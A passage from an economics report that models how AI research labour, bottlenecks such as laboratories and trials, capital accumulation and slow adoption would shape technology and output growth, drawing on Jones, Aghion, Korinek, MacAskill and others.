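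This version fits the past about as well as the power law does. It makes research labour more effective in the early decades, but raising β from 2.4 to 2.7 offsets the difference, so both equations produce the same total rise in TFP and the same slowdown. Over the period, their predicted growth rates never differ by more than about 9 percent, or roughly 0.15 percentage points of TFP growth a year, which is less than actual TFP growth varies from one decade to the next. Erdil and colleagues found that the data often fail to show that research labour has any effect at all, so we can hardly use them to determine the exact shape of that effect.

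If research labour doubles every year, growth starts at 1.25 percent a year and fishing-out is included, the power law gives growth of 19.9 percent after ten years and 81 years of progress over the decade. The amended logarithm gives 4.8 percent and 32 years. With the logarithm, growth peaks just below 5 percent between the seventh and eighth years and then declines, even though research labour keeps doubling. This is because each doubling adds only a fixed amount to the research that gets done, while every advance in technology makes the next one harder by a fixed percentage, and the growing difficulty eventually outweighs the added research.

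## Research inputs that do not double

The calculations so far treat an AI researcher as a full replacement for a human one. But research also needs laboratories, instruments, volunteers for medical trials and computing power for experiments, and there may be tasks that only people can do. An input or task that research needs but that does not grow with AI labour is a bottleneck. How much a bottleneck limits innovation depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

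### Three degrees of substitution

Suppose research uses AI labour and laboratories, which matter equally at the start. AI labour doubles every year for ten years, while the laboratories do not change. Together they supply effective research effort, which replaces research labour in the idea production function. Each input starts at 1, so effort also starts at 1.

If AI labour can do everything a laboratory does, AI labour and laboratories are perfect substitutes, and research effort is their average. After ten years, AI labour is 1,024 and effort is about 512. Effort is doubling almost every year by this point, so the growth rate of technology approaches 21.7 percent a year, the full effect found earlier.

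If σ is 1, effort is the square root of the product of AI labour and laboratories. Each extra 1 percent of AI labour adds 0.5 percent to effort, however few laboratories there are per AI researcher. Ten doublings of AI labour multiply effort by only 32, and steady-state growth is half as high, at 10.8 percent.

If σ is 0.5, effort is the harmonic mean of the two inputs:

effort = 1 / (0.5 / AI labour + 0.5 / laboratories)

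If a project needs six months of analysis followed by six months of experiments, AI can speed up the analysis, but the experiments still take six months. Research effort therefore never exceeds twice its starting value. If AI labour has a weight of 90 percent and laboratories have 10 percent, the limit is ten times the starting value. This follows from Amdahl's law and matches the limit in *The Novelty Bottleneck*.

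The table gives new calculations for all these cases, with λ at 0.75, β at 2.4 and technology initially growing by 1.25 percent a year.

| Substitution between AI labour and laboratories | Effort after ten years | Growth of A after ten years | Steady state | Years of progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, equal weights | 512 | 18.6% | 21.7% | 66 |
| σ = 1, equal weights | 32 | 6.9% | 10.8% | 30 |
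| σ = 0.5, AI weight 90 percent | 9.9 | 3.1% | 0% | 27 |
| σ = 0.5, equal weights | 2.0 | 1.4% | 0% | 13 |

Even perfect substitution gives 66 years of progress here rather than the earlier 81, because the half of the starting effort that comes from laboratories never grows. In the bottom row, growth peaks at about 1.7 percent in the fourth year and then declines, since ideas keep getting harder to find while effort has almost stopped rising. A thousandfold rise in AI labour adds only four years to the 8.7 years of progress that the decade would have brought if neither input had grown.

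The zeros in the steady-state column come from holding the laboratories fixed, because when σ is below 1, the slowest-growing essential input sets the long-run growth rate. If the laboratories grew by 4 percent a year, as research effort has in the past, growth would eventually return to 1.25 percent.

### When people can change tasks

A microscope cannot do a nurse's job, but people can move to where they are needed. If AI takes over 90 percent of researchers' tasks, all the researchers can work on the other 10 percent, which puts ten times as many people on each remaining task. Aghion, Jones and Jones model research as a large set of essential tasks, some of which machines can do. When machines are plentiful, their model implies that

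effort = people × (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −2, so the ceiling at 90 percent automation is 100 times the original effort, compared with ten times if nobody changes tasks.

The next table applies this to a decade that starts at parity. The number of human researchers stays constant, AI labour doubles every year, and σ is 0.5. On the tasks AI can do, it is interchangeable with people. Effort is 1 when people work alone.

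| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling on effort | Effort after ten years | Growth of A after ten years | Years of progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4.0 | 2.0% | 19 |
| 90% | 100 | 93 | 7.2% | 55 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 946 | 18.9% | 81 |
| 100% | none | 1,025 | 19.7% | 81 |

If AI can do 90 percent of research tasks, the bottleneck from the remaining tasks has no effect for the first three years. People move to those tasks from the ones AI can do, and they run short only when AI labour is nine times as large as human labour. If AI can do 99 percent, the remaining tasks hardly matter within the decade, though they would in the next one.

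These figures assume that any researcher can do any task. But a chemist who has spent a career designing molecules cannot run a surgical trial the next month, and equipment usually cannot be repurposed. The true ceiling at 90 percent automation is therefore probably between 10 and 100.

### Partial and full automation

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, a one-time rise in the share of automated tasks raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate if σ is below 1 and β is positive. As the economy accumulates machines, people become the scarce input, and growth returns to the rate that the number of researchers can sustain. If σ is exactly 1, the same rise in automation permanently raises growth, because machines, which can accumulate, then have more weight in production.

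When machines do every research task, the flow of new ideas depends on the quantity of machines, and new ideas raise the output that pays for more machines. In the model, income then becomes infinite in a finite time if β is below 1. Estimates of β for the whole economy are between 2 and 3, so automating research would not by itself produce that result. Automation also does not remove fishing-out. Aghion and colleagues compare researchers to fishermen and note that better fishermen would not "change what is in the pond".

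They also describe a path between these two cases, on which AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People never disappear from research, but they crowd into an ever smaller part of it, and effort keeps growing:

growth of effort = growth in the number of people + (rate at which their share of tasks shrinks) / (1 − σ)

This formula gives how fast automation must be for effort to double every year despite the bottleneck. If σ is 0.5 and the number of people is constant, their share of tasks has to shrink by about 35 percent a year, continuously compounded, so it halves every two years. After a decade, people would be doing one thirty-second of the tasks they did at the start. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) argue that automation can overcome bottlenecks if it advances fast enough.

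Past automation was far slower. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several US industries and estimate when machines took over each one. They estimate that the share of tasks left to people across private business fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023. This decline of 1.7 percent a year halves the share in about 41 years. In their calibration based on the computer industry, the share initially falls by 4 percent a year, a rate that would halve it in 17 years. ChatGPT's estimates of when tasks were automated decades ago are weak evidence, but even if these rates were wrong by a factor of two, they would be far below 35 percent. The rates also describe the production of goods and services, and AI could automate desk research much faster.

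Incentives can create another bottleneck. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues consider inventions that take two steps, the first done by machines and the second by people. If AI makes the first step very fast, a rival's invention soon displaces each new one, so inventors have less time to earn a profit. Firms then fund less of the human research needed for the second step. In the extreme case, they fund none and growth tapers off.

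### What a research budget buys

Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, who developed that model with two co-authors, later adapted it to assess particular fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he models how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget progresses as AI improves. The gain depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the tasks depend on each other. He assumes the laboratory can shift the money AI saves to the remaining tasks.

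About two thirds of research spending in rich countries goes on people. If σ were 0.5 and machines became infinitely productive at everything the other third pays for, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third goes on buildings, materials, telescopes and centrifuges. If AI could do only half of what it pays for, progress would be just 1.44 times as fast, even with infinitely intelligent AI.

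The speedup becomes large only when AI also takes over people's work. If machines are infinitely good at all their tasks, progress is 4 times as fast when AI takes over 25 percent of human research tasks, and 225 times as fast when it takes over 90 percent. The second figure is 2.25 times the hundredfold ceiling above because the money once spent on machines can now be spent on people too. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, however capable it is. If it takes over 80 percent, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as today's to reach a tenfold speedup.

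These multiples describe the initial pace of progress, before fishing-out slows it. If β is 2.4 and duplication is ignored, a 225-fold acceleration would eventually make technology about 9.5 times as advanced as it would otherwise be. That gain is still equivalent to around 180 years of progress at the old pace.

### Evidence on substitution in research

The choice of σ = 0.5 has some empirical support. Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how members' abilities combine in teams across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. According to Jones, σ was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field, so a brilliant team member only partly makes up for a weak colleague. But the data cover people working with other people, so applying the result to AI systems and laboratory equipment is an extrapolation.

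Computers provide a more direct precedent. Jones remarks that a regression his computer runs in a minute would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by nearly that much. Aghion and colleagues note that the fastest computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. If arithmetic could easily have replaced other research inputs, progress would have accelerated sharply decades ago.

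This history is good evidence that σ is below 1. It is a weaker guide to the effects of AI, because a calculator took over one narrow task and people still had to choose the question, design the study and interpret the result. AI could take over many tasks at once. Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than superhuman skill at a few of them.

Researchers can measure the share of research tasks that AI can do. In PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate machine-learning papers, graders split 20 papers into 8,316 tasks, and the best system in 2025 scored 21 percent. If AI could do that share of all research tasks, and people moved freely to the remaining ones, then with σ at 0.5 research effort could rise at most 1.6-fold. The ceiling rises steeply as the share approaches 100 percent, so the calculation would need a new measurement for a later system.

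### Simulated paths to 2060

Jones and Tonetti build these bottlenecks into a model of the whole economy and simulate it. Research in their model uses general output rather than researchers specifically, so anything that holds back the production of goods also holds back research. They set σ at 0.3, λ at 1 and β at 3. New ideas improve machines much more than people, so machines take over more tasks, output rises, and a fixed share of the larger output pays for more research.

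In one simulation, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen in private business since 1950, 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth in income per person starts at 2 percent and reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, the results look the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep 3 percent of them.

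The other simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, at 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

The gap comes from how strongly ideas, automation and output feed back on one another. Jones and Tonetti summarise this strength in one number, which is 0.95 in the private-business case and 2.06 in the computer case. Growth explodes if the number is above 1. In the private-business case, where it is just below 1, growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year, but so slowly that the first decades look almost normal.

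Neither simulation tests a yearly doubling of research labour. Both hold research spending at a fixed share of output, so it can grow only as fast as the economy, by a few percent a year at first. If research spending doubled every year, the same equation would make the stock of ideas grow by 23 percent a year, compared with 1 percent at the start of the simulations. Bottlenecks would still slow how quickly those ideas raise income, but the simulated acceleration is gradual partly because research spending is assumed to be a fixed share of output.

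Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model because it has no digital workers whose number grows with investment in AI, and because it treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so AI research cannot speed itself up. Coey also doubts that λ and β would stay the same if AI helped scientists find earlier work and choose better experiments.

Coey's other objections concern how the model treats bottlenecks. In the model, an advance in ideas raises the productivity of machines on all tasks by the same proportion. Real firms would direct research at the tasks holding them back, because improvements there would be worth most. The model also assigns each task entirely to machines or entirely to people, whereas AI often helps a person do a task faster. If that help doubled people's productivity on the tasks left to them, it would double the ceiling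 on output.

These omissions are serious, and including most of the missing factors would make growth faster. But Coey offers no alternative simulation and accepts that building one is much harder than listing what to add. Directing research at a bottleneck helps only if research can ease it. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power plants, which cannot become much more efficient because of physical laws.

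### Getting more from the same laboratories

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow research, but argue for several reasons that they would not prevent a century of progress in a decade.

Abundant AI labour could partly make up for a shortage of experiments. A laboratory could spend the equivalent of millions of researcher-years choosing an experiment, designing it and analysing the data. AI researchers could also often do without new experiments by reusing old data or running simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse think simulation could work in materials science, robotics and pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body absorbs and clears a drug. In the model, careful planning makes each laboratory count for more, and simulation raises σ.

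They also expect the supply of experiments to grow. When laboratories are the bottleneck, investors have a strong reason to build more, and people whose desk work AI has taken over could help run them, with robots following later. If σ is below 1, this growth matters more than anything that happens to AI labour. If laboratories expanded by 20 percent a year, technology could grow by 5.7 percent a year in the long run, while a yearly doubling of laboratories would restore the full 21.7 percent. In AI research, the supply of chips for experiments has recently been more than doubling each year, although a chip running an AI researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time.

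MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much fixed physical inputs reduce growth by assuming that σ is 1 and giving cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, roughly its share of research spending. If cognitive labour doubles every year while physical inputs stay fixed, steady-state growth is 15.2 percent. By the same formulas as before, that growth produces 47 years of progress in ten years.

They allow for the drag by raising the increase in cognitive labour needed for a century of progress from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Their own equation requires about 24,000-fold if much of the increase comes at the start, and about 80,000-fold if AI labour grows steadily from the human level. Their slower scenario, in which AI labour grows ten-million-fold, easily exceeds both figures. Ten yearly doublings, about a 1,000-fold increase, fall short of both. If σ is 0.5 and physical inputs stay fixed, no quantity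 of AI labour is enough. Their argument therefore depends on substitution being easier than it has been within research teams, or on the number of laboratories growing too.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that overall progress is an average over fields, so slow fields need not hold back the rest. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth of progress. Benjamin Jones disagrees because an economy combines the products of different fields, and combining them may create a second set of bottlenecks.

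### Mathematics and drug development

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so its progress in 2026 provides a partial test. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 and over 64 times the earlier average pace. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

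In October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. They estimate very roughly that each result cost only $100 to $1,000 in computing. For 42 percent of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so checking those proofs also needed little human time.

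A field can speed up this much only if people are no longer a tight bottleneck. With λ at 0.75, a 64-fold rise in pace requires a 256-fold rise in effort. If σ is 0.5 and the number of mathematicians is constant, that is possible only when AI does at least fifteen sixteenths of the essential tasks, even if every mathematician moves to the remaining sixteenth. This calculation is only illustrative, because the number of solved problems does not measure technology. AI systems became more capable as well as more numerous during the year, and they were working through problems that had accumulated over decades, so the pace may not last.

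Solving a problem is also only one step towards a practical use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He expects some uses to appear once mathematicians understand the ideas behind the results, unless people leave that work to AI as well. If people do the work themselves, their time to read and understand proofs will be the scarce input in mathematics.

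Finding a medicine involves many steps that AI cannot do by reasoning alone. In Benjamin Jones's account of cancer research, scientists identify a mutation, work out the structure and behaviour of the protein it affects, and look for a compound that disrupts it. They then have to test that compound in cells, animals and people. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the protein structures DeepMind's AI model AlphaFold predicted in one year would have taken about 80 years to determine by experiment. Drug development as a whole did not speed up nearly as much. Benjamin Jones (2026) explains in *AI in Research & Development* that a promising protein or material is often the starting point of a research project.

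Choosing better drug candidates can yield more medicines from the same number of trials, but only up to a limit. Suppose one in ten medicines entering human trials proves safe and effective. An AI system that never picked a failure would get ten times as many medicines from those trials, and greater intelligence could not improve on that. Producing more medicines would then require more trials, with more volunteers and clinics, or simulations that regulators accept in place of trials.

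The length of trials has a different effect from their number. If testing takes six years but companies can test many medicines at once, the gains arrive six years later, with no limit on how many medicines follow. But if each generation of medicines has to build on trial results from the last, companies can complete fewer than two generations in a decade, however many AI researchers there are.

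## From faster innovation to measured output

When research labour doubles every year, the technology level eventually grows by 21.7 percent a year. Output per worker would eventually grow even faster, because a more productive economy can build more machines and buildings for each worker. But building them takes years, and firms also take years to adopt new ideas. People may also choose to spend their extra income on things AI has not made easier to produce.

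### Adding capital

In the standard textbook equation, output depends on technology, capital and labour:

output = A × capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The equation implies that

growth of output per worker = growth of A + α × growth of capital per worker

If capital grows as fast as output, this simplifies to

growth of output per worker = growth of A / (1 − α)

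With α at 0.4, technology growth of 21.7 percent a year raises output per worker by 36 percent a year, doubling it about every two years. If capital per worker instead kept growing by about 2 percent a year, as it would have without AI, output per worker would grow by 22.5 percent a year.

Capital would lag behind output for a long time. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume that the US capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output and that 5 percent of it wears out each year. To keep that ratio while output grew by 36 percent a year, the economy would have to invest 144 percent of its output. The ratio of capital to output therefore has to fall before the two can grow at the same rate.

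The next table shows how long this takes. It is a new calculation that uses the earlier path for technology (λ = 0.75, β = 2.4) and assumes that research labour doubles every year from year 0 and that investment stays at 25 percent of output.

| Year | Growth of A | Growth of capital per worker | Growth of output per worker | Output per worker (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 |
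| 5 | 9.8% | 3.3% | 11% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 19.9% | 10% | 24% | 3.3 |
| 15 | 21.5% | 22% | 30% | 13 |
| 20 | 21.7% | 31% | 34% | 64 |

In year 10, output per worker grows by 24 percent, compared with the 33 percent it would reach if capital had kept up. A country can close some of the gap by borrowing abroad, but the world as a whole cannot.

AI could also raise α, capital's share of income, by letting machines do work that people do now. If α rose to 0.55, the same growth in technology would eventually produce 48 percent growth in output per worker. Diminishing returns to capital weaken as α rises and disappear if machines can do everything.

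### Two units for the same ideas

Some papers measure ideas by how much they raise TFP, and others by how much they raise the productivity of labour alone. A labour-augmenting idea affects only labour's 60 percent of income, so raising TFP by 1 percent takes a labour-augmenting gain of 1.67 percent. The same discoveries therefore count as 21.7 percent growth in TFP units or 36 percent growth in labour-augmenting units.

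The fishing-out parameter changes with the units too. Korinek and colleagues take the β of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated in TFP units and multiply it by 0.6, which gives 1.86. They then add 1 because they measure research by the goods and services it uses, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured it in researchers. As technology improves, wages rise, and the same amount of goods pays for fewer researchers. The result, 2.86, is close to 3.1, but the two values use different units for both technology and research.

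The result of the doubling calculation depends heavily on whether research is measured by the number of researchers or by spending. With λ at 1, TFP eventually grows by 22 percent a year if the number of researchers doubles every year, but by 14.5 percent if the research budget does. The second figure is lower because wages rise with technology, so a doubled budget hires fewer than twice as many researchers. Correcting for wages in this way is right for human researchers but not for AI ones, because an AI researcher costs only as much as its computing, and the price of computing has been falling fast.

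### How much growth comes from research at all

All of these figures are calculated as if research caused all past TFP growth. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025, estimates that private and public R&D together account for about 0.4 percentage points of US TFP growth a year, or half the total. R&D accounts for only 20 percent of the growth in labour productivity since 1988. About half of that growth came from more capital per worker, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

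If half of TFP growth comes from research and the other half would happen without it, the ratio of research-driven growth to research effort is half as large. TFP growth under a yearly doubling then settles at about 11 percent instead of 22, assuming that only discoveries made by research make later ones harder to find. Output per worker would eventually grow by about 19 percent a year.

The 20 percent figure probably understates what research has contributed to living standards. In growth accounting, a new machine counts as a contribution from capital, even if firms bought it only because better technology made it worthwhile. If 0.4 points of TFP growth also led to the capital investment that normally follows, research would account for about a third of labour productivity growth. AI might also add to the other sources of growth, for example by advising managers or spreading existing knowledge.

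Research's small share of past growth is also weak evidence about what a much larger research force would contribute. Research contributed 0.4 percentage points a year when research effort was growing by about 4 percent a year. The argument from history is strongest if AI adds modestly to research but takes over a great deal of ordinary work.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues model that case. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, which describes the model as the work of its economics team. One of the five authors is Charles Jones, and all the calculations here use his version of the idea production function.

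AI affects output in the model mainly by doing ordinary cognitive work, such as reviewing a contract. The gain in TFP is roughly the product of four numbers:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain each time

In the extreme scenario for 2030, the four factors are 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The last is a logarithm and means that productivity on the task more than doubles. The product is about 0.14, and in the exact solution TFP is 13 percent above its path without AI. GDP is 32 percent higher, largely because the capital stock is 56 percent larger. GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the final year.

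| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Stock of ideas above the path without AI | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.61% |

The extreme result depends on how easily the economy can add capital. When Korinek and colleagues make capital much slower to respond to higher returns, the gain in GDP falls from 32 to 21 percent. When they assume unlimited capital is available at an unchanged return, the gain rises to 43 percent.

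The last row of the table shows that research adds almost nothing by 2030, even though the model uses the same idea production function as the doubling calculation, with λ at 1. This is because research input is a share of GDP, and that share follows the same path with or without AI, so AI raises research input only by raising GDP. In the extreme scenario, both end up 0.28 log points (32 percent) higher than without AI. If research input stayed that much higher permanently, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10 percent larger, but most of that gain would take decades to arrive.

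### Why the two calculations differ

A rise of 32 percent is 0.4 of a doubling. Research labour that doubled every year would double three and a half times between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Under the Anthropic model's own idea equation and parameters, that would make the stock of ideas 14 percent larger by 2030 than without AI, and the stock would be growing by 11 percent a year. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about the amount of research rather than how research turns into ideas.

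A fixed share of GDP is a cautious assumption for AI. If the price of AI research halves, the same budget buys twice as much, and Korinek and McKelvey estimate that a dollar recently bought about 16 times as much useful AI output each year as the year before. The Anthropic model counts cheaper research only to the extent that it raises GDP. Korinek and colleagues say their innovation effects are "likely a lower bound", partly because the model leaves out some feedback between research and automation. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one economist who reviewed the draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

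However, the starting point matters as much as the growth rate. If AI did 1 percent as much research as people in mid-2026 and that amount doubled every year, total research labour would be about 10 percent higher by 2030 than without AI, which is less than in the extreme scenario. A small effect from AI research is therefore plausible over three or four years, even if the doubling happens.

Growth from automating ordinary work also runs out, unlike growth from research. By the model's formula, if AI did every cognitive task in the economy at no cost, TFP would be about 2.6 times as high. Growth would then return to normal unless robots also took over physical work. Doubling research labour every year for ten years raises TFP slightly more, and TFP is still growing by 20 percent a year at the end of the decade.

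### The case against double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas doubt that either route will soon produce growth above 10 percent. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding and that standard growth theory allows growth to explode too. They think 4 to 5 percent a year is a much more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. In their view, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

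- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI has automated.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates R&D, which makes technology grow explosively.

They recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, which is more than twice the usual pace. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make it ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. In the table above, output per worker rises 13-fold in 15 years, so anyone who accepts that calculation has to find such a rise believable.

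The claim that all five must hold seems too strong. The extreme Anthropic scenario reaches 15 percent with almost no contribution from research and no automation of physical work. Conversely, if TFP grew by 20 percent a year, output would grow at a double-digit rate without any automation of ordinary jobs. Cyber incidents would keep growth low only if they destroyed a larger share of output every year, since losing a constant share would lower the level of GDP but not its growth rate.

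The assumption about buyers is harder to dismiss. In the extreme scenario, capital income is 81 percent higher than without AI, while total labour income is almost unchanged. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that displaced workers spend less and that firms cut production or investment in response.

Epoch AI has published the opposing case. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled it out. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations with *GATE* in which growth can pass 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent. These results assume a σ of about 0.6 between tasks, and a lower value would weaken them.

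*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a bet in which William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The bet is worth taking for MacAskill's side if they think the chance of this is above 20 percent.

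In the doubling calculation, if total research labour began doubling every year in January 2027 and firms used every new idea immediately, output per worker would first rise by more than 15 percent in 2033, the last year of the bet. But total research labour could double that soon only if AI were already doing most of the world's research.

### Slow adoption

TFP rises when firms use an idea, which can be long after somebody has it. The history of earlier technologies suggests long delays, and surveys of AI show that a technology can spread widely before it has much effect. In a survey of 6,000 executives by Nicholas Bloom and coauthors, summarised in Princeton (2026), about 70 percent of the executives' firms used AI, but the executives reported little effect on productivity over the previous three years. Those who used AI themselves averaged an hour and a half a week. The executives expected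 AI to double productivity growth over the next three years.

Korinek and colleagues use a much lower figure from a US Census Bureau survey, in which 18 percent of American firms were using AI in late 2025. They assume that in mid-2026 firms used AI for only 10 percent of the work it could affect, because even firms that have adopted it use it for few tasks. In their extreme scenario, this share reaches 60 percent by 2030.

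A simple way to add adoption to the doubling calculation is to assume that firms close a tenth of the gap between the technology they use and the best available each year, a rate chosen for illustration. At the old pace of innovation, firms would be about 11 percent behind the best technology. If the best technology improved by 21.7 percent a year, they would end up 68 percent behind. The technology in use would eventually grow just as fast as the best technology, but it would reach each level about five years later than if the gap had stayed at 11 percent.

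That delay makes a large difference over 15 years. The next table shows output per worker after 15 years as a multiple of its starting level, with average yearly growth in brackets. Investment stays at 25 percent of output throughout.

| Research labour | Firms adopt at once | Firms close a tenth of the gap each year |
|---|---|---|
| Total doubles every year | 12.8 (18.5%) | 4.0 (9.7%) |
| AI doubles every year from 1 percent of human research | 2.5 (6.2%) | 1.6 (3.1%) |
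| No AI | 1.4 (2.1%) | 1.4 (2.1%) |

Moll and Imas's baseline of about a twofold rise falls between the two figures in the middle row. Their forecast is therefore compatible with AI research labour doubling every year for 15 years, as long as AI starts out doing only a small part of the world's research. Most of the growth comes late in the period, which the averages don't show.

AI might also speed up adoption, for example by rewriting a firm's software or training its staff, but it cannot easily make regulators act faster or end a ten-year lease early.

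### Spending on what stays scarce

GDP growth is an average of growth across products, weighted by what people spend on each. When a product becomes cheap, people often buy more of it but spend less on it in total, so its growth counts for less.

Suppose people spend 90 percent of their income on goods that producers make 30 percent more efficiently each year, and 10 percent on services that never improve. Overall productivity grows by 27 percent a year at first. If σ is 0.5, spending shifts towards the services, and productivity growth falls to 20 percent after ten years, 9 percent after twenty and 3 percent after thirty. If the improving goods start with only half of spending, growth is 15 percent at first and 5 to 6 percent after ten years. The shift in spending could therefore end a period of very fast growth, but it can prevent one only if AI improves a fairly small part of what people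 buy.

Charles Jones makes a related argument in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he compares production to a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises one of his illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent over a few decades.

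The 19 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. A standard production function gives that figure if half the inputs become unlimited, σ is 0.2 and nobody changes jobs. With σ at 0.5, output doubles. If the people and equipment that AI replaces all move to the remaining tasks, output rises 2.4-fold with σ at 0.2 and fourfold with σ at 0.5. The 19 percent is thus best read as the effect before people and equipment have moved. Jones and Tonetti found that machines took over tasks gradually for decades, which gives some support for the slow timing.

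Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts Jones's model but not his dates. Jones expects people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor extrapolates from METR's time horizons and predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. The evidence for this is weak, because METR's tasks are mostly software and don't test physical work such as lifting a patient.

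Some work may stay scarce even if machines could do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move to a "relational sector", where the person providing a service is part of what the customer pays for. He compares this to the movement of 40 percent of American workers off farms and into factories and offices. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, people will spend a shrinking share of their income on machine-made goods if the value of one more unit falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles. In the limit, nearly all income goes to things like live music and sport. People in that economy could be extremely rich while GDP grew slowly, because a concert would still need as many musicians as it does now.

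### What GDP misses

Official statistics may also miss some gains. GDP counts what people pay for, so a free AI tutor that teaches as well as a private one adds almost nothing to it, and lowers it if parents stop paying for lessons. GDP also excludes most unpaid work at home, so it would largely miss any time that AI saves people on chores.

Accounting rules distort the figures in both directions. An IMF commentary (2026) points out that companies often record the cost of training a model as a current expense, even though the model is an asset they will use for years. It argues that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution by counting huge outlays on data centres, and understates the wider effect by missing productivity gains elsewhere. It compares this to the early years of business computing, when the statistics also hid much of the benefit.

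These problems can hide a modest acceleration more easily than a large one. If factories, hospitals and builders were producing 20 percent more each year with the same staff, the increase would show up in sales, even if the statistics left out every free service.

Nothing on that scale has happened so far. In February the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that he estimated US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. He said the gains from earlier investment in AI were starting to appear, but that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. In late November the economist Justin Wolfers wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (2026) that the AI productivity boom had yet to arrive.

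Growth also rises slowly at first in the doubling calculation. Output per worker initially grows by 2.1 percent a year. If AI began by doing 1 percent as much research as people do, the growth rate would still be below 2.5 percent after five yearly doublings.

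## When research results enlarge the supply of AI researchers

So far in this report, the yearly doubling has been an assumption that does not depend on what the researchers discover. But some AI systems do research on AI. If they find ways to run models with less computing power, the same chips can support more AI researchers, who can then look for further improvements. This feedback could keep research labour doubling, or make it double ever faster, if improvements do not become harder to find too quickly.

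### One field with a fixed number of chips

Ord derives the condition from the idea production function. Take one field, research on AI software, and let A stand for software efficiency instead of TFP. If AI systems do all the research in this field, then

S = C × A

where C is the computing available to run them. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth of A = a × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = a × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

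With C fixed, whether growth in A speeds up or slows down depends on the exponent λ − β. If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds research more than the growing difficulty slows it, and growth is explosive. In this equation, A then becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. If λ equals β, software efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last.

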